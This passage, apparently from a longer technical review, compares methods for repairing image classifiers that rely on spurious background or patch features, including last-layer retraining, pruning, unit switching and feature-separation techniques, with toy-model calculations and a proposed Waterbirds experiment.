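If a network has already learned to recognise the bird, a better final layer may be enough to stop it from relying on the background, without separating the two features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the problem lies in the weights the classifier gives to the features, not in the features themselves.

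They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Pretraining on ImageNet may explain part of this, so they also trained small networks without it, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half (the spurious feature) and a harder picture in the bottom half. Even when a network scored 0% on its worst group, a new linear classifier could usually identify the bottom picture from the network's representation.

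### How to retrain the last layer

The repair that Kirichenko and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the usual way.
2. Discard the final linear classifier and freeze everything before it.
3. Assemble a small dataset with equally many images from every group. In the Waterbirds validation set, the smallest groups have 133 images, so this gives 532 in total.
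4. Train a new linear classifier on this dataset, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. It rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of images show blond men. Group DRO, which trains the entire network with a group label for every training image, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

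### How a linear classifier cancels the background

Suppose the toy network has two mixed units:

A = 0.6c + 0.4s and B = 0.4c + 0.6s.

Neither is pure, but a classifier can combine them to get

3A − 2B = (1.8c + 1.2s) − (0.8c + 1.2s) = c.

The classifier needs B because B responds more to the background than to the bird. Without B, the classifier would be left with 0.6c + 0.4s.

We can see what retraining changes by adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each unit and fitting a linear classifier by least squares.

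| Classifier | Weight on A | Weight on B | Score, without noise | Accuracy, matched groups | Accuracy, mismatched groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 95% agreement | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.54c + 0.44s | 100% | 72% |
| Retrained on balanced data | 1.73 | −0.77 | 0.73c + 0.23s | 99% | 91% |
| Exact cancellation | 3 | −2 | c | 92% | 92% |

The weight on B changes from positive to negative, so the classifier now subtracts background evidence that it used to add. This raises worst-group accuracy by 19 points without changing either unit.

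The retrained classifier still uses s a little, because cancelling s exactly needs large weights, which multiply the noise by 3.6. A single unit that held only c, with the same noise, would classify almost every example correctly, so separating the features inside the network could improve accuracy further. But separating them afterwards, using A and B, would not, because the noise is already in those units. If ICA worked perfectly on A and B, its direction for c would be 3A − 2B, which is the exact cancellation in the table.

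### Better accuracy from the same units

Le and colleagues scored each unit in their networks by how much of its heatmap falls on the background or patch. They then applied last-layer retraining to the same networks.

| Network and dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average spurious score, before | Average spurious score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
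| ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |

On ISIC, retraining set 80% of ResNet-18's classifier weights to zero, but the units still in use focused on the patches about as much as before. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining changes how the units combine but does not remove what the network has learned about the patches.

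An unchanged score does not show that the predictions still depend on the patch, since a classifier that cancels s has to keep using units that contain it. Inserting a patch is a better test. Le and colleagues report the results of this test for a simpler version of the repair, in which they fine-tuned ResNet-18's last layer on balanced ISIC data. Detection of malignant lesions rose from 57% to 75% without a patch and from 37% to 51% with one, so a patch lowered detection by 20 points before fine-tuning and by 24 points after. Accuracy on benign images without patches fell from 92% to 81%, so the main change was that the classifier predicted "malignant" more often. The full procedure reached 71% on the worst group and may have cancelled more of the patch's effect, but Le and colleagues had warned in their 2023 paper that a retrained model can do better on its worst group and remain susceptible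 to the spurious correlation.

### Pruning the network instead

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, take the opposite approach and change the representation. Their method, PruSC, needs no group labels. It assumes that images with the same spurious feature lie close together in the representation, and works as follows:

1. Divide the training images into eight clusters by their representations.
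2. Build a smaller dataset with equally many images from each class. Include every image that lies in a cluster dominated by another class, such as a landbird among waterbirds, and draw the rest evenly from the other clusters.
3. Learn an on/off switch for each frozen weight, as in the patch-removal experiment on ISIC. The training loss rewards correct answers and few active weights. It also pulls together images of the same class from different clusters, and pushes apart images in the same cluster.
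4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the smaller dataset.

In the 2025 analysis, PruSC raised ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 37% to 73%, about as much as last-layer retraining did, but it also lowered the average spurious score from 0.40 to 0.18. A blank heatmap scores 0, so some of this drop may come from units that pruning silenced. Still, the contrast with retraining suggests that PruSC removed some patch information from the representation.

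In the 2024 paper, Le and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the dataset from step 2. Worst-group accuracy on ISIC was 48.8%, compared with 75.1% for PruSC. Last-layer retraining reached 77.7% with a properly balanced dataset, which included malignant images with artificial patches. Changing the representation therefore helped most when the balancing was imperfect. However, PruSC also fine-tunes the weights it keeps, so pruning may not account for all of the improvement.

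### Switching off units that go with mistakes

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, select units by how they behave when the network is wrong. For each unit i and class y, they compute

δ = median activation on misclassified images of class y − median activation on correctly classified images of class y.

If δ is positive for any class, they set the unit to zero. The idea is that most misclassified landbirds are on water, so a unit that detects water is more active on them than on correctly classified landbirds. They then retrain the last layer on batches with the same number of images from each class, and alternate between selecting units and retraining.

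The method needs class labels but no group labels. It raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 83.1% on CelebA. Retraining on class-balanced batches without switching off any units reached only 82.7% and 53.9%, so much of the gain comes from switching off the selected units. They also have to be switched off completely. In one version of the CelebA experiment, multiplying the selected units by 0 gave 87.3%, but multiplying them by 0.2 gave 71.5%, no better than leaving them unchanged (73.0%). A classifier can undo the scaling by 0.2 by making its weights on those units five times as large.

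Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that units generally mix core and spurious features, and that a selected unit need not be purely spurious. In the toy model, the rule can keep one unit and delete another with nearly the same mixture. Suppose a network that misclassifies the mismatched birds has two ReLU units, one computing c + 0.9s and the other 0.9c + s. The unit c + 0.9s is always 0 on landbirds, and on waterbirds it is less active when the network is wrong, so the rule keeps it. The unit 0.9c + s has an activation of 0.1 on landbirds on water, which the network misclassifies, and 0 on landbirds on land, so the rule deletes it.

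Zheng and colleagues also prove that their method brings a model closer to an unbiased one, but the proof doesn't fully explain their experimental results. It assumes that every unit contains the core and spurious features in about equal proportion. In its solution, the classifier's weight on the core feature increases, but its total weight on the spurious feature stays the same. With 95% agreement and little noise in the spurious feature, both weights are about 0.9. The two features would then nearly cancel in mismatched examples, and the classifier's accuracy on them would be close to chance.

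The method works better when it finds the units using validation images rather than training images, which the network may have memorised. With training images, worst-group accuracy reached only 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the data are already partly balanced. CelebA is a fairer test because men make up only 6% of the blond people in its validation set, about the same as in training.

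### Shifting units towards an unbiased mean

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, estimate what the average representation of each class would be if the data were balanced:

1. Compute the average representation, or centroid, of each class.
2. Split each class into images that lie closest to their own centroid and images that lie closer to another class's.
3. Average each part separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages.
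4. Learn a scale w and a centre b for each unit, or channel, so that the new value w(x − b) + b moves every image towards the midpoint for its class.
5. Train a new classifier on the transformed units, drawing equally from both parts.

In the toy model, let one unit hold c and another hold 2s. The waterbird centroid is (1, 1.8) and the landbird centroid is (−1, −1.8). A waterbird on land is at (1, −2), much closer to the landbird centroid, so step 2 puts it in the minority part. The midpoint between this point and a waterbird on water, at (1, 2), is (1, 0), where the background coordinate is zero. Step 4 then leaves the first unit unchanged and scales the second to zero.

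The split requires a strong shortcut. If ρ is the share of examples in which the features agree and B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core one, Li and colleagues prove that it works when

(2ρ − 1)²B⁴ > 1.

At 95% agreement, the method can find the mismatched examples only if B exceeds about 1.05, which is also the threshold above which the toy network misclassifies them early in training. If the shortcut is weaker, the mismatched examples stay closest to their own centroid and the method misses them. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation.

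Their proof also assumes that core and spurious features have separate units. Rescaling a unit that holds c + 2s, where c is the core feature and s the spurious one, leaves their ratio unchanged. Rescaling therefore relies on the network having already separated the features, although the new classifier can still cancel some of the remaining spurious feature.

On Waterbirds, the transformation alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%. Drawing equally from the two parts without the transformation raised it to 86.9%. Using both raised it to about 91%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with no specified spurious feature, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%.

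The table compares the four methods using a ResNet-50. The starting points differ slightly because each paper trained or quoted its own baseline.

| Method | Group labels for the repair | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | for a small balanced set | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| PruSC | none | 74.9% → 82.5% | 49.7% → 89.7% |
| NeuronTune | none | 72.6% → 92.2% | 47.2% → 83.1% |
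| Channel shifting | none | 72.6% → 91.1% | 47.2% → 84.3% |

### What retraining depends on

Last-layer retraining tends to help only when its data are better balanced than the original training data, and to hurt when they are worse balanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original and the retraining data, while keeping the amount of data constant. MultiNLI was a partial exception, because worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

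Methods that don't use group labels often balance the groups indirectly. Hill and colleagues examined one that weights each example by exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gives the correct label and γ is a constant. Suppose p is 0.90 when the toy features agree and 0.26 when they conflict. With γ = 4.6, each conflicting example counts 19 times as much as an agreeing one, which balances a 95:5 split. But the researcher has to find a suitable γ, and the method fails if the network has memorised the examples.

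Zheng and colleagues give a formula for the same dependence. In their model, when the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core one, its weight in the best retrained classifier is about 2p − 1, where p is now the share of retraining examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The weight is 0.9 at 95% agreement and reaches 0 only at 50%.

Retraining also cannot use a core feature that the network never learned well. In the experiment with two-part images, Kirichenko and colleagues could not reliably recover the core feature when the bottom half showed a car or truck and the digit predicted the label perfectly. They found a milder limit in ImageNet networks, which tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on images without their usual textures raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the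 whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

Finally, a balanced dataset protects only against the shortcuts that someone has balanced. ISIC images may also contain rulers, surgical marks and black borders. Equal numbers of malignant and benign images with patches would not stop a new classifier from relying on rulers. Methods that don't use group labels can catch a shortcut that nobody has named, but only if it causes errors or visible clusters in the available images.

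### When separation still matters

Last-layer retraining is the better choice if the only goal is accuracy on known groups, the network has learned the core feature, and balanced data are available. It takes minutes and has one setting to tune, so there is little reason to run ICA first.

Separating the features can still help in auditing a network for unknown shortcuts, because the classifier's weights can be misleading. In the toy model, B has a large weight because the classifier subtracts it, so someone who looked only at the size of the weights might conclude that the classifier relies on the background. With a direction for s alone, an auditor could recognise the background feature and measure its effect. As with class-wise PCA, the separation need not be perfect.

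Editing requires more precision. To change the background in the representation without changing the bird, we would add 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B for each increase of 1 in s. With two units, we could work out this direction from the exact classifier, because only one direction leaves its score unchanged. In a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units, there is a 2,047-dimensional space of such directions, and we cannot tell from the classifier which one corresponds to the background.

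Robustness is hardest to guarantee for new kinds of data. The retrained toy classifier, 0.73c + 0.23s, is 91% accurate on mismatched examples. If backgrounds in new data were three times as strong, its accuracy on mismatched examples would fall to 54%, while exact cancellation would stay at 92%. But even exact cancellation works only if the ratio of A's response to B's is the same for every background. If snow raised A by 0.4 and left B unchanged, the score would rise by 1.2, enough for the classifier to label a typical landbird as a waterbird. ICA's direction for c would fail in the same way, because it is the same combination of A and B. To rule out this failure, the network would have to keep the background out of the bird's units.

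## What would a better separation method need?

A method for separating the bird from the background inside a trained network would have to work when the two features are correlated. The network would also have to mix the features in a way that can be reversed. There would have to be a way to tell which of the separated parts is spurious, and the network would have to use those parts in its own computation. Researchers have worked on each of these problems, but mostly one at a time.

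### A weaker assumption than independence

ICA fails on the toy model's training data because c and s are not independent there. But a weaker assumption still holds, which is that every combination of their values occurs, however rarely. The set of values that a variable can take is its support, and two features have factorised (or independent) support if

{pairs (c, s) that occur} = {values of c} × {values of s}.

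Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, explain that the support of two features should factorise if neither feature causes the other and they are correlated only through a common cause that can make combinations rare but never impossible. Rabbits and the sea violate these conditions because rabbits cannot swim, so the animal rules out that background.

In the toy model, factorised support identifies the true features, c and s, at any correlation below 1. The table compares c and s with the mixed pairs that had lower mutual information than they did.

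| Pair of outputs | Possible combinations | Combinations that occur | Largest distance from a possible combination to a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and s | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (c + s)/2 and (c − s)/2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| c and (c − s)/2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

An output that mixes c and s takes at least three values, and the other output takes at least two. That makes at least six possible combinations, but there are only four groups, so some combinations never occur.

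Wang and Jordan tested a similar score on four image datasets with known features, subsampled so that the features had correlations above 0.8. They mixed the features with random cubic polynomials and checked whether the score distinguished the true features from the mixtures. It correctly identified the true features in 89% to nearly 100% of pairs. Total correlation, which extends mutual information to many variables, did so in 86% of pairs on one dataset but only 7% to 16% on the other three. On those three, the true features usually scored as more dependent than the mixtures, as in the toy model. The test favours the support score, because polynomials bend a rectangular support into curved shapes that are easy to recognise.

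### Learning features with factorised support

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, built this assumption into training. They used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short, noisy code and reconstruct the image from it. A common variant, the β-VAE, also pushes the entries of the code towards independence. Roth and colleagues added a penalty for missing combinations. For each pair of entries, it is

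max over combinations (a, b) of the distance from (a, b) to the nearest example,

where a and b are values that the two entries take somewhere in the batch. The total penalty adds this up over all pairs. They check only pairs because no dataset of realistic size contains every combination of many features.

They trained on Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes, with artificial correlations between features, and tested on images in which the features were uncorrelated. The table gives the median disentanglement score. A score of 100 means that each entry of the code matters for only one feature.

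| Correlations in training | β-VAE | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair of features | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One feature with all the others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The penalty helped in every row. One of its largest gains came with no correlation at all, so it must do more than help the network cope with dependence. Scores still fell as correlations were added, perhaps because the support factorised in theory but not in the sampled data. In the rows for one to three pairs, features that run from 0 to 1 have a joint density proportional to exp(−(z₁ − z₂)²/0.02). Opposite extremes are then e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as matching values, so no real sample would contain them.

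The Waterbirds dataset does contain every combination, but a training batch may not. Waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of the training set, so almost half of random batches of 64 images would contain none. The penalty would then push the network to fill a gap that does not exist in the full data.

Outliers cause the opposite problem, because a single odd example can make a missing combination look present. Wang and Jordan suggest using percentiles instead of the maximum and minimum. But each conflicting group in the toy model holds only 2.5% of the examples, so replacing the minimum with the 5th percentile would make both groups look absent. Without labels, it is hard to tell a rare group from a few outliers.

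### Linear unmixing without independence

Roth and colleagues train a new encoder from images. If a trained network has already produced the representation, a linear method may be enough. Erdogan (2022), in *An Information Maximization Based Blind Source Separation Approach*, asks the user to specify a region that contains the features, such as the square in which both lie between −1 and 1. The method then looks for outputs that stay inside the region and spread out as much as possible, as measured by the determinant of their covariance matrix. If W is the matrix that turns (c, s) into the outputs, then

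det(covariance of outputs) = det(W)² × det(covariance of c and s).

In the toy model, the last factor is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 whatever W is, so the correlation does not affect which W is best. For c and s themselves, det(W)² is 1. We must halve c + s and c − s to fit them inside the square, which lowers det(W)² to ¼. The maximum is 1, and only c and s, up to order and sign, reach it. The four groups lie at the corners of the square, so any W that enlarged its area would push a corner outside.

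Erdogan compared this method with ICA on mixtures of five artificial sources. ICA's results worsened as the sources became more correlated, while the new method's worsened only slightly. Bozkurt, Isfendiyaroglu and colleagues (2022), in *Correlative Information Maximization Based Biologically Plausible Neural Networks for Correlated Source Separation*, found the same pattern with a correlation parameter of up to 0.8. They also recovered three videos almost perfectly from five mixtures, although the most correlated pair had an average correlation of only 0.38. Neither study tested its method on a neural network's representation, where nobody knows the region in advance.

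Support-based methods would have trouble with ISIC, even though its correlation is only about 0.3. None of its malignant training images has a patch, so only three of the four combinations of diagnosis and patch occur, and the support lacks one corner of the rectangle. The same three points would also fit a different pair of features, "benign with a patch" and "benign without a patch", with malignant images having neither. For these methods, a moderate correlation with an empty group is worse than a strong one with a few exceptions of each kind.

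### Learning from differences between examples

Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of examples instead. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give the example of a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each description involves five concepts, but only three of them differ. If a representation is z = Af, where f is the list of features and A is the mixing matrix, then

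difference in z = A × (difference in f).

The difference in f can have many zeros even when f itself has few. The autoencoder encodes and decodes these differences linearly, with a limit on how much the code may change on average.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the best code recovers the features up to order and scale, under four conditions:

- The representation is a linear function of the features.
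- The mixing of the features that vary is reversible.
- For every feature, the pairs in which it stays fixed include, between them, changes in all the others.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The proof shows that any mixture of the true features would change in more entries on average. The features may be correlated.

The toy model violates the last condition because its features have only two values. The table shows how many outputs change when we pair its training examples at random.

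| Difference between the two examples | Share of pairs | Changes in c and s | Changes in c and c − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.25% | 0 | 0 |
| Both features, same direction | 45.125% | 2 | 1 |
| Both features, opposite directions | 0.125% | 2 | 2 |
| Only c | 4.75% | 1 | 2 |
| Only s | 4.75% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The mixed pair is sparser because bird and background usually change together, which leaves c − s at 0. It is sparser whenever c and s agree in more than two thirds of the examples, which corresponds to a correlation above about 0.33. If the strength of the background varied continuously, the two features would almost never change by exactly the same amount, so c − s would nearly always change too. But the limit used in practice applies to the size of the changes, not their number, so the method could still choose a mixture that changed only slightly.

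The experimental results are better than this calculation suggests. Joshi and colleagues applied the method to representations from Gemma-2-2B and measured how strongly the learned entries correlated with the true concepts. On a dataset with two correlated concepts, the method scored 0.90, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary sparse autoencoders and 0.77 for a supervised linear probe. However, at most one concept changed in each pair of that dataset, so much of the separation came from how the data was paired. Joshi and colleagues say that in practice any two texts can form a pair, but random pairs from a strongly correlated dataset would rarely differ in only one concept. More encouragingly, Mueller and colleagues found that the method kept working until the correlation reached 1.

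Better pairs are easy to construct with Waterbirds. Two images with the same class label have the same c, so s can differ between them while the kind of bird stays the same. Pairs in which the kind of bird changes but the background doesn't are harder to find, because choosing them requires background labels.

### When the mixing cannot be undone

The linear methods all assume that a representation is a weighted sum of features. Without some restriction like this, no unsupervised method can be guaranteed to recover the features. Roth and colleagues cite proofs of this by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019).

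An example shows the difficulty. Take two independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

1. Stretch each one so that its distribution becomes Gaussian.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Independent Gaussians of equal variance remain independent under rotation.
3. Squeeze each result back to an even spread between 0 and 1.

The new features are also independent and evenly spread, but each mixes the two originals. For instance, the values (0.9, 0.5) become (0.82, 0.82). Because the steps are reversible, we can generate the same data from either pair of features, so we cannot tell from the data which pair is the original.

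Factorised support alone does not distinguish the two pairs, since both fill the same square. Wang and Jordan prove that features with factorised support are unique, but only under extra conditions. One is that an output that depends on a feature must do so across the whole range of the other features. The example fails this condition because the dependence disappears at the edges of the square. They added conditions after colleagues found a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem.

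Additional information can also resolve the ambiguity. Roth and colleagues note that paired examples or auxiliary variables can make recovery provable. Suppose we also have data from a second environment, where the first feature varies more than before. The original features are still independent there, but the rotated features are correlated, so we can reject the rotated ones.

Mixing in a network's final representation may be closer to linear, because a linear classifier has to use it. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger et al., 2024) proves a result of this kind for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. In its model, the hidden variables behind the data lie on a sphere, and the learned representation is a linear function of them. If the representation also has length 1, that function is a rotation or reflection. This would justify the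 formula z = Af, but finding A would still require another method.

Such a guarantee probably does not cover a network trained only on Waterbirds. The network can distinguish the two classes with a single direction, such as c + 0.9s, and no linear map recovers both c and s from one number. Networks pretrained on ImageNet are better candidates, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes make its labels vary in many more ways.

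Anyone with group labels can check whether the mixing looks linear. If it is linear, moving a bird from land to water should change each unit by the same amount for both kinds of bird. Suppose c is the bird type and s is the background, each coded as ±1, and that one ReLU unit computes c + 0.9s and a second computes −c − 0.9s, with negative values set to 0. The move then changes only the first unit for one kind of bird and only the second unit for the other, so the mixing is not linear.

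| | On water | On land | Effect of moving from land to water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | (1.9, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (1.8, 0) |
| Landbird | (0, 0.1) | (0, 1.9) | (0, −1.8) |

The background affects a different unit for each kind of bird, so no single direction can represent it. In a real network, we could use the average representations of the four groups to compare the background's effect for each kind of bird. If the two effects point in very different directions, no linear method, including ICA, can fully separate the features.

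### Which part is spurious?

Even a perfect separation leaves a choice about which part to discard, and as *ZIN* proves, one training distribution cannot settle it.

One way around the limit is to make causal assumptions. Wang and Jordan's CAUSAL-REP first estimates a hidden common cause from the inputs alone, then looks for features that still affect the label after adjusting for that cause. In five tasks on CelebA portraits, with the correlation reversed between training and testing, it was only 1 to 3 points more accurate than an ordinary network. On Kindle reviews, it beat logistic regression on a counterfactual test set (57% to 47%) but did much worse on ordinary reviews (62% to 85%). When the core and spurious features are perfectly correlated, CAUSAL-REP captures neither.

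Data from several environments give more direct evidence of which feature is spurious. Suppose c and s agree in 95% of one photo collection and 70% of another. The recovered c predicts the label perfectly in both, while the accuracy of s drops from 95% to 70%, which marks s as spurious. This comparison fails if s is equally reliable in both collections. It can also point to the wrong feature if careless labelling makes c less accurate in one collection while s stays reliable.

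A person who knows what the task is meant to be can often decide which features are spurious without a second dataset. Neuhaus and colleagues relied on this knowledge to pick out spurious PCA components. Separation makes such judgements easier only if it produces a manageable number of recognisable parts.

Using background labels to choose which part to discard can go wrong on the original training data, even if we pick the part that correlates most strongly with them. Suppose a method recovers c exactly and s with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. The noisy s has a correlation of 0.894 with the background label, while c has a correlation of 0.9, so we would discard c, the bird feature. On balanced data, the correlation for c falls to 0 and the choice is obvious. A small balanced set is enough to make this choice, even if the separation method used unbalanced data.

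### Does the network use the part?

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that a layer may clearly separate two kinds of input without that difference affecting the output, for example because the next layer multiplies it by zero. A direction found from activations alone may therefore have no effect on the network's output.

They propose looking for features in centroids instead. For a given input, the centroid is

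μ = Jᵀ1,

where J is the table of derivatives of a network component's outputs with respect to its inputs, and 1 is a list of ones. Each entry of μ is the total effect that a small change in one input would have on all the outputs. The Linear Centroids Hypothesis states that a network's features correspond to directions among these centroids.

To test it, Walker and colleagues coloured pictures of clothing and varied how well the colour predicted the type of garment. A linear probe could read the colour from ordinary activations even when the colour was random. It could read the colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour was relevant to the task. This suggests that centroids filter out information the network does not use. But when colour and garment are strongly correlated, a probe can also guess the colour from the garment, so part of the increase in its accuracy on centroids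 may not reflect colour information.

Walker and colleagues call a feature spurious if the network represents it without using it. The network does use shortcuts, so centroids should reveal them rather than remove them. Centroids also do not necessarily separate shortcuts from core features. For example, when a ReLU unit that computes c + 0.9s from a core feature c and a shortcut s is active, its derivatives with respect to c and s are 1 and 0.9, the same weights as in the original mixture.

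Centroids also cannot help in the layer just before a linear classifier. The classifier's derivatives are its weights, so every image has the same centroid. In that layer, however, the effect of a direction is easy to calculate. If d is the direction for a feature and w is the classifier's list of weights, raising the feature by 1 changes the score by w·d. Take the two units A = 0.6c + 0.4s and B = 0.4c + 0.6s from the retraining example, with classifier weights of 0.72 and 0.26. The background's direction is (0.4, 0.6), and

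0.72 × 0.4 + 0.26 × 0.6 = 0.44,

which is the classifier's reliance on s.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use the network's computation to split individual units. They assume that a unit with several meanings receives each one through a different set of connections, or circuit. The method works as follows:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each image, multiply the activation of every unit in the layer below by its effect on the chosen unit. This estimates how much each lower unit contributed.
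3. Sort the images into clusters with similar contributions, usually two, and treat each cluster as a separate "virtual" unit.
4. Assign a new image to the cluster whose contributions are closest to its own.

One unit in a ResNet-50 responded to both lipstick and boars, and PURE separated the two. In a ResNet-101, Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the image patches within each cluster were. They found that PURE's clusters were more coherent than those from a method that compared the images' activations, but they did not test PURE on shortcuts or measure worst-group accuracy.

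PURE suits features that activate a unit in different images, such as the ISIC units that respond to the lesion in some images and the patch in others. It is less suited to features that usually appear together. For example, the images that most activate the toy unit c + 0.9s are all waterbirds on water. The bird and the background contribute to the unit's activation in the same proportion in each image, so there is only one cluster. If we added images that activate the unit less strongly, PURE might separate "waterbird on water" from "waterbird on land", but these are groups of images rather than features.

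### A test on Waterbirds

A direct comparison would apply ICA, PCA, a sparse autoencoder, and Darbinyan and colleagues' supervised autoencoder to the same Waterbirds representations. It could use one ResNet-50 that keeps its ImageNet weights, so that the correlation affects only the separation method, and another fine-tuned on the biased images, so that the correlation affects the features themselves.

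The experiment would vary the share of birds on the mismatched background while keeping the number of images fixed. Shares of 50%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0% correspond to toy correlations of 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.98 and 1. With five runs each, this makes 4 × 7 × 2 × 5 = 280 fits, most of them fast because the representations stay frozen. The supervised autoencoder, which uses background labels, would serve as a reference, but it could not balance the groups at 0% because the mismatched groups are empty.

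The standard training set is probably too small for ICA, which might find directions that isolate single images. Pasting each bird onto several backgrounds would provide more data, and all the methods should use the same images. A second version of the sparse autoencoder should also be trained on general photographs, since SHIFT probably succeeded partly because its training data was more varied.

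For each fitted method, the test would proceed as follows:

1. Use a small balanced set with background labels to rank the components by how well they predict the background.
2. Replace the top 1, 5 or 20 components with their average values and rebuild the representation. As a control, do the same with random directions.
3. Measure worst-group accuracy on new images with the original classifier.
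4. Retrain the classifier on the biased data and measure again.

Retraining the classifier on biased data shows whether the shortcut comes back. Balanced data would hide the differences between methods, because a new classifier can cancel out the background even when the features remain mixed.

Worst-group accuracy alone would not show whether a method had removed only the background. To measure side effects, we could place each test bird on both land and water and compute

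remaining background effect = average distance between the two versions after removal / average distance before removal.

A value of 0 means that the background no longer affects the representation. A new probe, trained and tested on balanced data, would show how much information about the kind of bird remains. Both measures are needed because deleting the whole representation would also give a value of 0, but the probe would then do no better than chance.

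The same pairs allow a stricter test of editing. We could replace the background components of a bird on land with those of the same bird on water, instead of averaging them. If the method has separated the features, the result should match the real representation of the bird on water. Joshi and colleagues used a similar comparison, based on the angle between predicted and actual changes.

The toy model predicts that ICA will do better than PCA at a correlation of 0.4 and lose that advantage at 0.6 or above. A support-based method, if we added one, should keep working until the mismatched groups become too small to distinguish from outliers. If ICA still isolated the background at a correlation of 0.9, the cause would have to be something the toy model leaves out, such as continuous variation in how strongly the background appears. If removing the component ICA found raised worst-group accuracy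 but the probe could no longer detect the bird, that component would have been a mixture of bird and background.
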